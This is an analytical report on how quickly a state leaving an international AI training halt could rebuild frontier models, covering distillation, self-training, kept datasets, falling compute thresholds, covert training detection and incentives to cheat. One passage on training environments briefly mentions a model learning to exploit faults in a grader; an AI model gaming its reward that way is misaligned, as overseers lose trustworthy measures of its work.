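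These companies could use increasingly strong teacher models because American developers kept releasing them. A halt would stop these releases, and the best teacher at the start would still be the best ten years later. Student models could approach its performance, but surpassing it would be much harder. So some of the rapid catch-up of recent years would presumably end, even if research continued.

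### Generating answers and checking them

Even if the agreement has removed the strong models and only small ones remain, a small model can still help produce a better one if checking an answer is easier than finding it. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution in k attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. A program can pick out the correct attempts by comparing them with the known final answer. Training the model on those attempts makes it more likely to solve similar problems the first time, and the process can then be repeated with harder ones.

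In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on its own reasoning. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and when the model failed, they gave it the answer and asked for an explanation. On a test of common-sense questions it reached 72.5%, almost the same as a version of GPT-3 some 30 times larger that was given ordinary training on the same questions. On school arithmetic it reached only 10.7%. GPT-2 could not improve this way even on simple arithmetic, because it produced too little correct reasoning to learn from.

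*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) went much further. Over four rounds, models with seven billion weights or fewer searched for solutions to 747,000 problems, and a second small model learned to score each step. A seven-billion-weight Qwen model rose from 58.8% to 90.0% on the MATH test when it could search through many solutions before answering. The experiment still relied partly on a strong teacher, because a model with 236 billion weights generated the data for the first round. The team stopped after the fourth round because it had run out of good problems. Of 20 unsolved problems the team inspected, 19 had the wrong answer in the answer key.

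Weaker models can even be better for producing training data. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's Gemma 2 models with 9 billion and 27 billion weights. With the same compute, the smaller model could make three times as many attempts. It solved 11% more of the problems and its solutions were more varied, though more of them reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Models trained on its data, including the 27-billion-weight model itself, generally did better than those trained on the larger model's data. This worked because the problems had known answers and the student was already a larger pretrained model.

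### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

Reinforcement learning can use the same checkers to grade a model's answers, without first building a dataset of correct ones. DeepSeek started from its pretrained V3 model and rewarded little more than correct answers in the right format. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no examples of reasoning from a stronger model. V3 was very large, though, and the 32-billion-weight model's score of 47.0% shows that the method achieves less with a weaker starting model.

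Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The trained models did much better on the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

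*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found exceptions after training a 1.5-billion-weight model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model could solve some puzzles that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. The starting model was one of DeepSeek's R1 students, so it had already learned from a strong teacher. Long training may well extend what a small model can do, but nobody has shown that it can bring one to the frontier.

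The gains from reinforcement learning also level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared training recipes using more than 400,000 chip-hours. In each case, performance followed an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Some recipes had a higher ceiling than others, but many popular adjustments only helped the model reach its ceiling sooner. A state could therefore not make up for a model's small size just by training it for longer.

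### Using small models to filter data and write code

A small model can also help with pretraining a larger one. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) used a model with 125 million weights to measure how predictable each document was, then used those measurements to choose training data for a model with three billion weights. This reduced the number of steps the larger model needed to match its performance on unfiltered data by a factor of up to 1.45. That reduction equals about four months of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, and a state could gain it only once from a given filtering method.

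Using models to write code has so far given similarly limited savings in training. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) used Gemini models to propose programs and automatic tests to select the best ones. It sped up one important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Today's models are much better programmers, as the speedrun results showed, but a small model trained under a strict limit might not be.

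These methods reduce the cost of a large training run or the work of preparing it, but the state would still need the chips to run it.

### Imitation, collapse and the importance of the base model

In 2023 there were good reasons to think that distillation mostly copied style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned to sound confident and well organised, but they hardly improved on tests of facts, programming and reasoning unless the training data closely matched the test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from building better base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained).

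The R1 and s1 results show that this was too pessimistic about distillation, at least where the teacher writes out its reasoning and somebody can check the answer, but they support the point about base models. The s1 student scored 84% on MATH-500 before it saw any of the 1,000 examples, so it can't have learned mathematics from them. It probably learned to reason for longer and more carefully with what it already knew.

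Two reinforcement learning experiments suggest that a small improvement in training can bring out abilities a model acquired in pretraining. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model of the same size on a number puzzle. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%, apparently because Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon bad approaches. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its MATH-500 score still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

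Training on model output can also make models worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of language models, each on text from the one before. Rare words and facts disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. To see why, suppose each generation draws 100 numbers from the previous generation's bell curve and fits a new curve to them. The expected variance shrinks by 1% each time because a finite sample tends to miss the extremes, so after 100 generations only about 37% remains.

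Model collapse, in which models get worse as they are trained on other models' output, is a fairly weak obstacle to rebuilding. The damage was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each round of training. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that models did not collapse when new synthetic data was added to the old human data instead of replacing it. A state that left an agreement would still have the text people had written before the halt. Programs that check answers also help, because they add information the model lacked. Collapse is a more serious problem in subjects such as strategy or persuasion, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

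### What a pretraining limit would miss

Post-training adds a lot of capability for little compute, so an agreement that limited only pretraining would leave a large gap. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty closes part of it by separately limiting further training of older models. The table compares that limit with the examples above, using the chip speed assumed earlier. The figure for R1 is based on DeepSeek's report that its post-training took about 147,000 chip-hours. It is probably too high, because chips do less arithmetic per second when they generate text.

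| Training | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|
| s1 | 10¹⁹ |
| R1's 32-billion-weight student | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| R1's own post-training | Up to 2 × 10²³ |
| Draft limit for further training of older models | 10²³ |

The draft would restrict post-training like R1's, or come close to doing so. The two distillation runs fall far below the limit, and also below the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring starts. The s1 run used 16 H100s, exactly the number the draft lets people keep outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size could train R1's 32-billion-weight student in about three days.

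A limit low enough to catch s1 would also cover a huge amount of ordinary research. Parties could instead count the teacher model's compute toward the student's total. Any model trained on R1's outputs would then exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, because R1 alone took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would need to know where the training data came from, but a worked solution in a dataset may not reliably show which model wrote it.

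Among permitted models, strong reasoning models whose full working is visible would therefore shorten rebuilding most, especially if the state also has a capable base model to train. Many such models already have open weights, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Models offered only through a commercial service are easier to control. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. *The Distillation Game* found that student models learned less from summaries of a model's reasoning than from the full text, but still learned something, so hiding the working would only partly limit distillation.

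Small models trained from scratch under the threshold would shorten rebuilding much less. If post-training is worth about ten times a model's pretraining compute, as in the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, a permitted 10²⁴ FLOP model could match one pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP without post-training. But the lost frontier model also had post-training, so if it took 10²⁶ FLOP, the small model would still be about a hundredfold behind in compute. The state would have to make up the difference with better methods or more chips.

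## Kept training data and data pipelines

A state that trains a new model needs data, whether or not it has a teacher model. A leading laboratory holds web text at several stages of cleaning, books, model-written text, human experts' examples and ratings, and reinforcement-learning environments. Web text takes up the most space but is the easiest to replace.

### What a laboratory holds

Most developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that began in 2007, though OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) extracted the text of every page that Common Crawl had collected before 2023 into a dataset called DCLM-Pool.

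Cleaning removes most of this text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started from 96 Common Crawl snapshots and removed adult sites, non-English pages and very repetitive pages, which left 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot left 20 trillion, and filtering by punctuation, short lines and repeated lines left 15 trillion. They then had a Llama 3 model rate 460,000 pages for educational value and trained a small classifier on the ratings to select a subset called FineWeb-Edu.

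The table's sizes for the smaller datasets are estimates based on DCLM-Pool's ratio of about 1.5 bytes per token. The storage price is the one given earlier for model weights.

| Dataset | Tokens | Compressed size | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Pool, unfiltered | 240 trillion | 370 TB | $7,400 |
| FineWeb, cleaned | 15 trillion | 23 TB | $460 |
| DCLM-Baseline, strictly filtered | 3.8 trillion | 6 TB | $120 |
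| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 2 TB | $40 |

Working out how to clean the text took much more computing than running the final filter. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 small models to compare cleaning methods, using about 80,000 H100-hours, or $240,000 at the price used earlier. Running the educational classifier over all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100-hours. Some results were surprising, such as when the team removed duplicates across all snapshots at once and the text kept from an old snapshot was worse than the text removed from it.

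Li, Fang and colleagues ran 416 experiments and found that a very simple classifier was the best filter for training text. It worked best when its examples of good text came from a set of instructions with answers and from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, not from Wikipedia. Human judgements of text quality were of little use. A laboratory that kept its finished dataset but lost the records of such experiments would find it hard to improve it later.

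Human-written data costs far more than web text. Byrnes says in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from human experts. According to Interconnects, laboratories pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that looks almost identical to a popular test.

These figures don't separate reinforcement-learning environments from other data. Somebody has to check each environment's answers, because even the answers to ordinary mathematics problems can contain errors, as they did in rStar-Math. Some of this work is public, and *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a language model, cites Nvidia's open datasets for pretraining and post-training and Nvidia's open library of environments and graders.

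### How much better data adds

*DataComp-LM* fixes the model and training program and changes only the dataset. Other teams have run similar comparisons. The table includes MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which guessing scores 25%, and ARC, a test of school science questions.

| Model and training tokens | Test | Weaker dataset | Stronger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights, 350 billion | MMLU | FineWeb, 33 | FineWeb-Edu, 37 |
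| 1.7 billion weights, 350 billion | ARC | FineWeb, 46 | FineWeb-Edu, 57 |
| 6.9 billion weights, 276 billion | MMLU | FineWeb-Edu, 37 | DCLM-Baseline, 51 |
| 8 billion weights, 1 trillion | MMLU | FineWeb-Edu, 43 | DCLM, 53 |
| 8 billion weights, 1 trillion | Average of ten tests | DCLM, 57 | Nemotron-CC-HQ, 60 |

The first three rows come from Penedo and colleagues and from Li, Fang and colleagues, and the fourth comes from *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025). The last comes from Nvidia's tests of its own Nemotron data, as reported in *Physics of Language Models* (2026). In those tests, FineWeb-Edu scored 53, seven points below Nemotron. That gap is larger than the gain from the new model component that *Physics of Language Models* proposes.

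The DCLM-Baseline model trained on 138 billion tokens scored 38% on MMLU, slightly more than the FineWeb-Edu model trained on twice as many. At least on this test, switching from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-Baseline, both 2024 datasets, was therefore roughly equivalent to slightly more than doubling compute.

Li, Fang and colleagues also trained a larger-scale model that nearly matched Meta's Llama 3 8B on general language tests with 6.6 times less compute. That saving probably exaggerates the effect of the data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, well past the point of diminishing returns, so stopping earlier would have saved compute with any dataset. The new model was also weaker at code and mathematics.

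*It's All Training* (2026) compared models with 600 million weights. One trained entirely on synthetic data beat two trained on web data by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. The web models could not give valid multiple-choice answers until they had some post-training, and even then they scored at chance level on MMLU. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how closely the synthetic data resembled the tests.

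Filtering training data doesn't always improve a model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models with at least 330 million weights did better when trained on unfiltered web text than on any of five filtered versions, after many passes over the same text. The largest pool had only 10 billion tokens, so this may not hold for datasets with trillions. But it suggests that filters mainly save compute, and that a state with many chips and little text would want the raw archive as well as the cleaned one.

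### Data in estimates of algorithmic progress

Most estimates of algorithmic progress credit better methods with any improvement that compute doesn't explain. A better dataset doesn't change the number of operations in a training run, so its effect counts as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists data quality among the gains often called algorithmic progress.

The share that comes from data is disputed. Patel and Han's small models gained about three times as much from newer data as from newer designs. A participant in the discussion of *We run out of data in 2028-2031* gets a much smaller share, citing Gundlach and colleagues as explaining 6,930-fold of the 22,000-fold gain up to 2023 without data, which leaves a factor of about 3. The total given earlier for their work, about 3,360-fold, would leave a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues say much work remains to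 be done on data.

The two results may be compatible, because the 22,000-fold figure is based on how well models predict text, and better data may improve text prediction much less than it improves test scores. For example, FineWeb-Edu models did better than FineWeb models on tests of knowledge but were generally worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

If data accounts for a large share of progress, past rates of progress are a weaker guide to what a state could gain by reading papers, because it would also need the datasets. Patel and Han used datasets that anyone can download, but Penedo and colleagues say that developers often treat their methods of choosing data as trade secrets.

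### Data work during a halt

A compute limit would do little to stop people from improving datasets, because they could compare datasets using small training runs. The smallest DataComp-LM run takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 26 H100-hours, and costs about $80. Across ten datasets, scores at that size had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 6.9 billion weights, and the correlation rose to 0.98 for runs with 2.8 billion weights. All but the largest of the five standard run sizes use less than 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. However, nobody has shown that the datasets that do best in small runs would also be best for a frontier model.

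Permitted models could also rewrite old text. *Physics of Language Models* reports that a model trained on a fact 100 times in the same words may still fail to answer questions about it, but can use the fact after training on varied wordings. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with 100 billion weights would need about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens. That would take 1,000 chips six days, or several times longer if they generate text less efficiently than they train. Rewriting text is inference, so a limit on training would not cover it.

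### How stored data ages

New web text may become less useful for training because many publishers now block AI companies' crawlers and models write a growing share of what people post online. DCLM-Pool ends in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, so it contains very little chatbot text and includes pages whose owners might block a crawler today. A halt would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

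Still, the value of old archives is easy to overstate. In *It's All Training*, deliberately produced synthetic data did better than web text, so text written by models isn't necessarily bad for training. A careful developer could also filter much of the junk out of a new crawl.

A model trained on a ten-year-old archive would have no information about the events or software of the past decade. A state could add newer documents to the training data, or let the model look them up while answering. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time* found that FineWeb-Edu was slightly better than DCLM for a model to search, although it was much worse for training. An archive would therefore have some use even under a complete ban on training, because existing models could search it.

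A programming task in a training environment can become obsolete when the software it uses changes, though a state could store the old software with it. Tasks also lose value for training once a model can solve them all. An old library of tasks should be enough to rebuild models as capable as those from before the halt, but a state that wants to go further would need harder tasks.

### The order to destroy Anthropic's pirated books

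In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires the company to destroy the downloaded files and every copy made from them within 30 days of final judgment, then certify in writing to the authors' lawyers that it has done so. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). That put the deadline at about 19 August, except for any files Anthropic had another legal duty to keep.

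The settlement lets Anthropic keep any scanned copies of the same books. According to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, an earlier ruling in the case found that training on legally acquired books, including print books the company had bought and scanned, was fair use. Anthropic also stated that none of its commercially released language models had trained on the pirated collections. If that is right, destroying the files removed none of the data used to train those models. Some authors asked the court to order AI models deleted or to end training on scanned books, but the judge ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement.

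Anthropic's settlement covers 482,460 works. If each has 100,000 tokens, they contain about 48 billion tokens, or 0.3% of FineWeb. Anthropic downloaded millions of files, so the full collections were larger, and books are probably worth more per token than web pages. Even so, the settlement is weak evidence that a treaty could make a state give up its data. Other people still have the same books, and the destruction clause relies on a written certificate, with no inspection of the company's storage.

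### Whether an agreement could reach data

Some proposals for limits on AI mention data. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts research on selecting and generating training data, but this restriction doesn't require anyone to delete existing datasets. Plan A would keep some training data hidden and encourage companies to build large libraries of environments. A state that secretly copied such a library before leaving the agreement would have years of other people's work ready to use.

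Controlling web text seems hopeless because so many people already have it. Private training environments and expert-written examples are more realistic targets, since few organisations hold them. As with weights, inspectors could not rule out a hidden copy. They would also have to decide which collections to restrict, when some, such as sets of mathematics problems with answers, may be as useful to a school as to an AI developer.

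### How much time kept data saves

Keeping web text saves very little time while public copies exist. A state with a ten-gigabit connection could download all of the public dataset DCLM-Pool in three and a half days and clean it with published code. Running a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's over 15 trillion tokens would take 1,000 H100s about six hours. Even if text extraction and other cleaning took much longer, the whole job should take weeks.

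Replacing private environments and expert-written data would probably take several months, and perhaps more than a year for a large library. This is a guess based on how much companies spend, which is poor evidence of how long the work takes. A state could hire more people to write tasks in parallel, and AI agents could now do much of the programming. But the state might discover faults in a grader only after a model had learned to exploit them.

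If the state also had to spend a year building data centres, and could replace the data in eight months of that year, having kept the data would not bring the first training run forward. Kept data could save most of those eight months if the chips were already running under an agreement that permitted inference. The saving would be smaller if the state started pretraining on public text and finished its environments before post-training began.

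## Whether reconstitution time shrinks: a worked calculation

Better algorithms shorten only one part of rebuilding, the training run. A simple model shows how much difference that makes. It is an illustration with round numbers, not a published forecast:

T = B + K + C / (gᵗ × R)

T is the reconstitution time of a state that leaves an agreement after t years. B is the time needed to assemble chips and buildings. K is the extra time needed to recover know-how and data, not counting work that engineers can do during construction. The last term is training time, where C is the compute the lost model would have needed on the day the agreement began, g is the factor by which that requirement falls each year, and R is the number of operations per second that the state's chips can sustain.

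Suppose the state wants a model equal to xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The state has 10,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about 40% of the chip's peak speed, the figure Scher and Thiergart use as an example for training. The run would take 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

10,000 chips is very few for a great power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The example therefore fits a modest covert project, or a state with little hardware, better than it fits the United States or China openly leaving a halt.

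### Training time after three years

The table shows the same run after a three-year halt. The rates come from the estimates discussed earlier. A rate of 1.3 is close to Byrnes's figure for core algorithms alone, 3 is the most widely used estimate, 6 comes from test scores, and 60 is the top of Scher's range.

| Yearly factor g | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Training time on 10,000 chips |
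|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years |
| 1.3 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 years |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 54 days |
| 6 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 days |
| 60 | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 10 minutes |

The last row is not believable, because it would mean matching Grok 4 with about as much compute as GPT-2 took.

The starting point is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A state that had OpenAI's methods on the first day would need less than ten months for the run instead of four years. A fivefold saving equals about a year and a half of progress at g = 3, or six years at g = 1.3. The time needed to rebuild could therefore depend as much on which company's engineers a state employs as on how long the halt has lasted.

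The formula also assumes that methods keep improving at a constant rate, g, but g would fall during a halt if growing compute budgets drove much of past progress, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Under the research model of Whitfill and colleagues, if progress starts at threefold a year and research effort then stays level, the training run would take 7 to 11 months after three years, compared with 54 days if the threefold rate continues.

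### When one machine would be enough

A server with eight H100s performs about 10²³ FLOP in a year, roughly a five-thousandth of the target. A year of its computation would be enough after ln(5,000) / ln(g) years, which is about 32 years at g = 1.3, 8 years at g = 3 and 5 years at g = 6.

Astral Codex Ten argues that agreements that don't rely on trust become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anybody could hide a few scattered supercomputers. It expects an agreement to have at most a few decades before this becomes pressing. That timeline fits g = 1.3 much better than g = 3, although Plan A is designed to slow algorithmic progress.

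The eight-chip case probably comes later than the formula implies. A common way of training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so eight H100s have enough memory to train a network of around 40 billion weights, and researchers would have to fit the whole capability into it. If research effort stayed level, the model behind the 7-to-11-month estimate would put the date more than a century away. That projection is too long to be reliable, but it shows that the eight-year figure depends almost entirely on progress continuing at its past rate.

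### How fast a threshold has to fall

The parties must divide their compute threshold by g every year to hold the permitted capability constant. The table starts from the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Its last two columns show when a year-long run could exceed the lowered limit, first on 16 H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster the draft allows, and then on a single H100.

| g | Yearly cut | Threshold after five years (FLOP) | Years until 16 chips could exceed it | Years until one chip could |
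|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% | 2.7 × 10²³ | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 83% | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.9 | 2.4 |

At g = 3, the parties could enforce a falling threshold through monitored data centres for about 18 months. After that, lowering the threshold further would have little effect unless they also monitored smaller clusters. After four years, they would have to track individual chips. The single consumer graphics card that Barnett warns about would take somewhat longer to become a problem, because it is slower than an H100.

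At g = 1.3 the same policy looks workable, because the yearly cut is only 23% and inspectors would have six years to prepare for smaller clusters. The case for restricting research is therefore much stronger at the higher rate.

### When chips disappear faster than methods improve

So far the state has kept all its chips. If it loses a share d of them every year, R shrinks to R × (1 − d)ᵗ, and training time falls only if

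g × (1 − d) > 1

At g = 1.3, the training run would get longer as the halt went on if more than 23% of the chips were lost each year. That threshold rises to 67% at g = 3 and 83% at g = 6. Failures alone are unlikely to destroy two-thirds of a country's chips every year. If 10% fail each year, then after three years the run would take 2.5 years instead of 1.8 at g = 1.3, and 74 days instead of 54 at g = 3.

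Destroying chips gains a fixed amount of time. If inspectors destroyed 90% of the chips on the first day, every training run would take ten times as long, and better methods would offset this after ln(10) / ln(g) years, which is almost nine years at g = 1.3 but only about two at g = 3.

Both calculations assume that the state can't buy replacements. If computing power per dollar kept growing at the 1.3-fold yearly rate given earlier, a state that left after three years and could buy chips that day would get 2.2 times as many operations per dollar. With g = 3, the cost of the run would then fall 3.9-fold a year.

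### The floor under rebuilding time

The state still needs B and K however short the training run becomes. Here B is four months, based on the fastest buildout Finke cites, and K is two months, which is a guess. The table gives the total in months for the state with 10,000 chips.

| Length of halt | g = 1.3 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 years | 28 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 years | 16 | 6 | 6 |
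| 10 years | 9 | 6 | 6 |

At g = 3, nearly all the reduction in reconstitution time happens in the first three years. Extending the agreement by another seven years would then reduce reconstitution time by less than two months. At g = 1.3, it keeps shrinking for more than a decade. So with slower progress, reconstitution takes longer at every date, but the agreement also keeps weakening for longer.

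By contrast, a state that kept a million chips running to serve users would need about two weeks for a training run started on the first day of the agreement. It has nothing to build, so its reconstitution time is K plus those two weeks, or about two and a half months. Ten years of better methods could save it two weeks at most. The agreement is therefore weak against such a state from the start, but doesn't weaken much over time. Falling compute requirements matter mostly to those who are short of chips or want to go well beyond the old frontier.

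K may also grow as engineers forget. Suppose each year of the halt adds a month of relearning. At g = 3, reconstitution time for the state with 10,000 chips would then shrink for about three and a half years, until better methods save less than a month a year. It would reach a minimum of ten or eleven months and then lengthen to 16 months after ten years, still far below the original 54. At g = 1.3 it would shrink for almost ten years. The one-month figure is invented, and relearning presumably has an upper limit.

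### Rebuilding time and detection time

In the example at the start, rivals needed nine months to notice a breach and act. With the constant six-month floor, the total rebuilding time with 10,000 chips drops below nine months after about ten and a half years at g = 1.3, two and a half years at g = 3, and a year and a half at g = 6. If rivals could notice and act within six months, no improvement in algorithms would let this project finish first. Shortening the response from nine months to five would protect the agreement more than any plausible reduction in g.

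How quickly inspectors notice depends on where the training happens. At a declared data centre, they might need only a day. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a power meter installed outside the chips. Training repeats a cycle of calculation, so its power use has a regular rhythm. A program can look for that rhythm in what the operator says is inference. During a long training run, the test catches most disguised training within a day. The strongest disguise, which varies the amount of real work in each cycle, still goes undetected about one time in seven after a day, but it needs 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

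Better methods would offset the 93% penalty from that disguise in seven months at g = 3, or in two and a half years at g = 1.3. After three years at g = 3, the disguised run would take about 103 days on 10,000 chips that were already installed. Fast detection achieves little if governments respond slowly. If the other parties found out on the second day but took five months to act, the model would already be finished.

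Hidden sites are harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal a secret data centre. The 10,000 chips in the example would need two such sites. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued during the halt, with g = 3, the power needed to complete a given training run in a given time would fall almost fivefold a year. After three years, 12 megawatts would become about 110 kilowatts, enough for a hundred homes. Detection would then probably take longer while rebuilding time was still falling.

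### How cheaper rebuilding changes the incentives

A cheat's lead over its rivals, if they don't stop it and can only rebuild in turn, is

lead = N + D + T(rival) − T(cheat)

where N is the time before the rivals notice and D is the time they take to decide. If both sides can rebuild equally fast, the two rebuilding times cancel, so halving them leaves the lead unchanged. Cheaper rebuilding tempts the cheat because it is more likely to finish before anyone intervenes, but it also spares the rivals a long wait with no comparable system of their own.

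With unequal hardware the effects don't cancel. Suppose a hidden project with 10,000 chips starts three years into the agreement, at g = 3, and needs eight months of training. Its rival has a million chips in declared data centres and needs two. If the rival takes four months to notice and five more to decide, the hidden project is ahead for three months. If the rival has planned in advance and decides in one month, it finishes a month before the hidden project. At g = 1.3 the hidden project needs 28 months and never gets ahead, even against the slow rival. Better methods help the hidden project much more than its rival, whose training time was already short.

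Rivals' ability to recover quickly should discourage cheating if they still have working data centres, prepare their response in advance, and have far more compute than the cheater. A three-month lead may be worth little to a small project. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research on the scenario, estimates that a tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of its rival's chips would be about 36 times slower, and in three months would make as much progress as the rival could in two and a half days.

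The temptation to cheat outweighs the reasons not to when a short lead can become permanent. One case is a state with as much compute as its rivals, because no compute disadvantage offsets its lead. Another is the dry tinder that Davidson describes for Forethought, which might let a secret project gain a decisive advantage within a week. A short lead could also become permanent after a halt that had dismantled the legal data centres, because rivals would have to build new ones before they could train. A cheat could also use its lead to sabotage its rivals as they rebuild.

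Whether a covert project is worth attempting depends on the gain from winning and the loss from failing, as well as the chance of success. AI Futures Project, in a passage quoted by a commenter on its blog, puts that chance below 10% under Plan A and concludes that a covert project would not be worth trying. At exactly 10%, cheating is worthwhile if the gain is more than nine times the loss. If faster rebuilding raised the chance to 30%, the gain would need to be only about 2.3 times the loss.

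The commenter objects that the loss may be close to zero, because China could sign the agreement, run a covert project anyway, and gain from slower American progress even if the project failed. This objection is strongest if discovery only ends the agreement, since by then China would have lost little and the United States would have lost years. It is weaker if the other parties can impose a penalty that outlasts the agreement, or if China also fears what an unrestricted race would produce.
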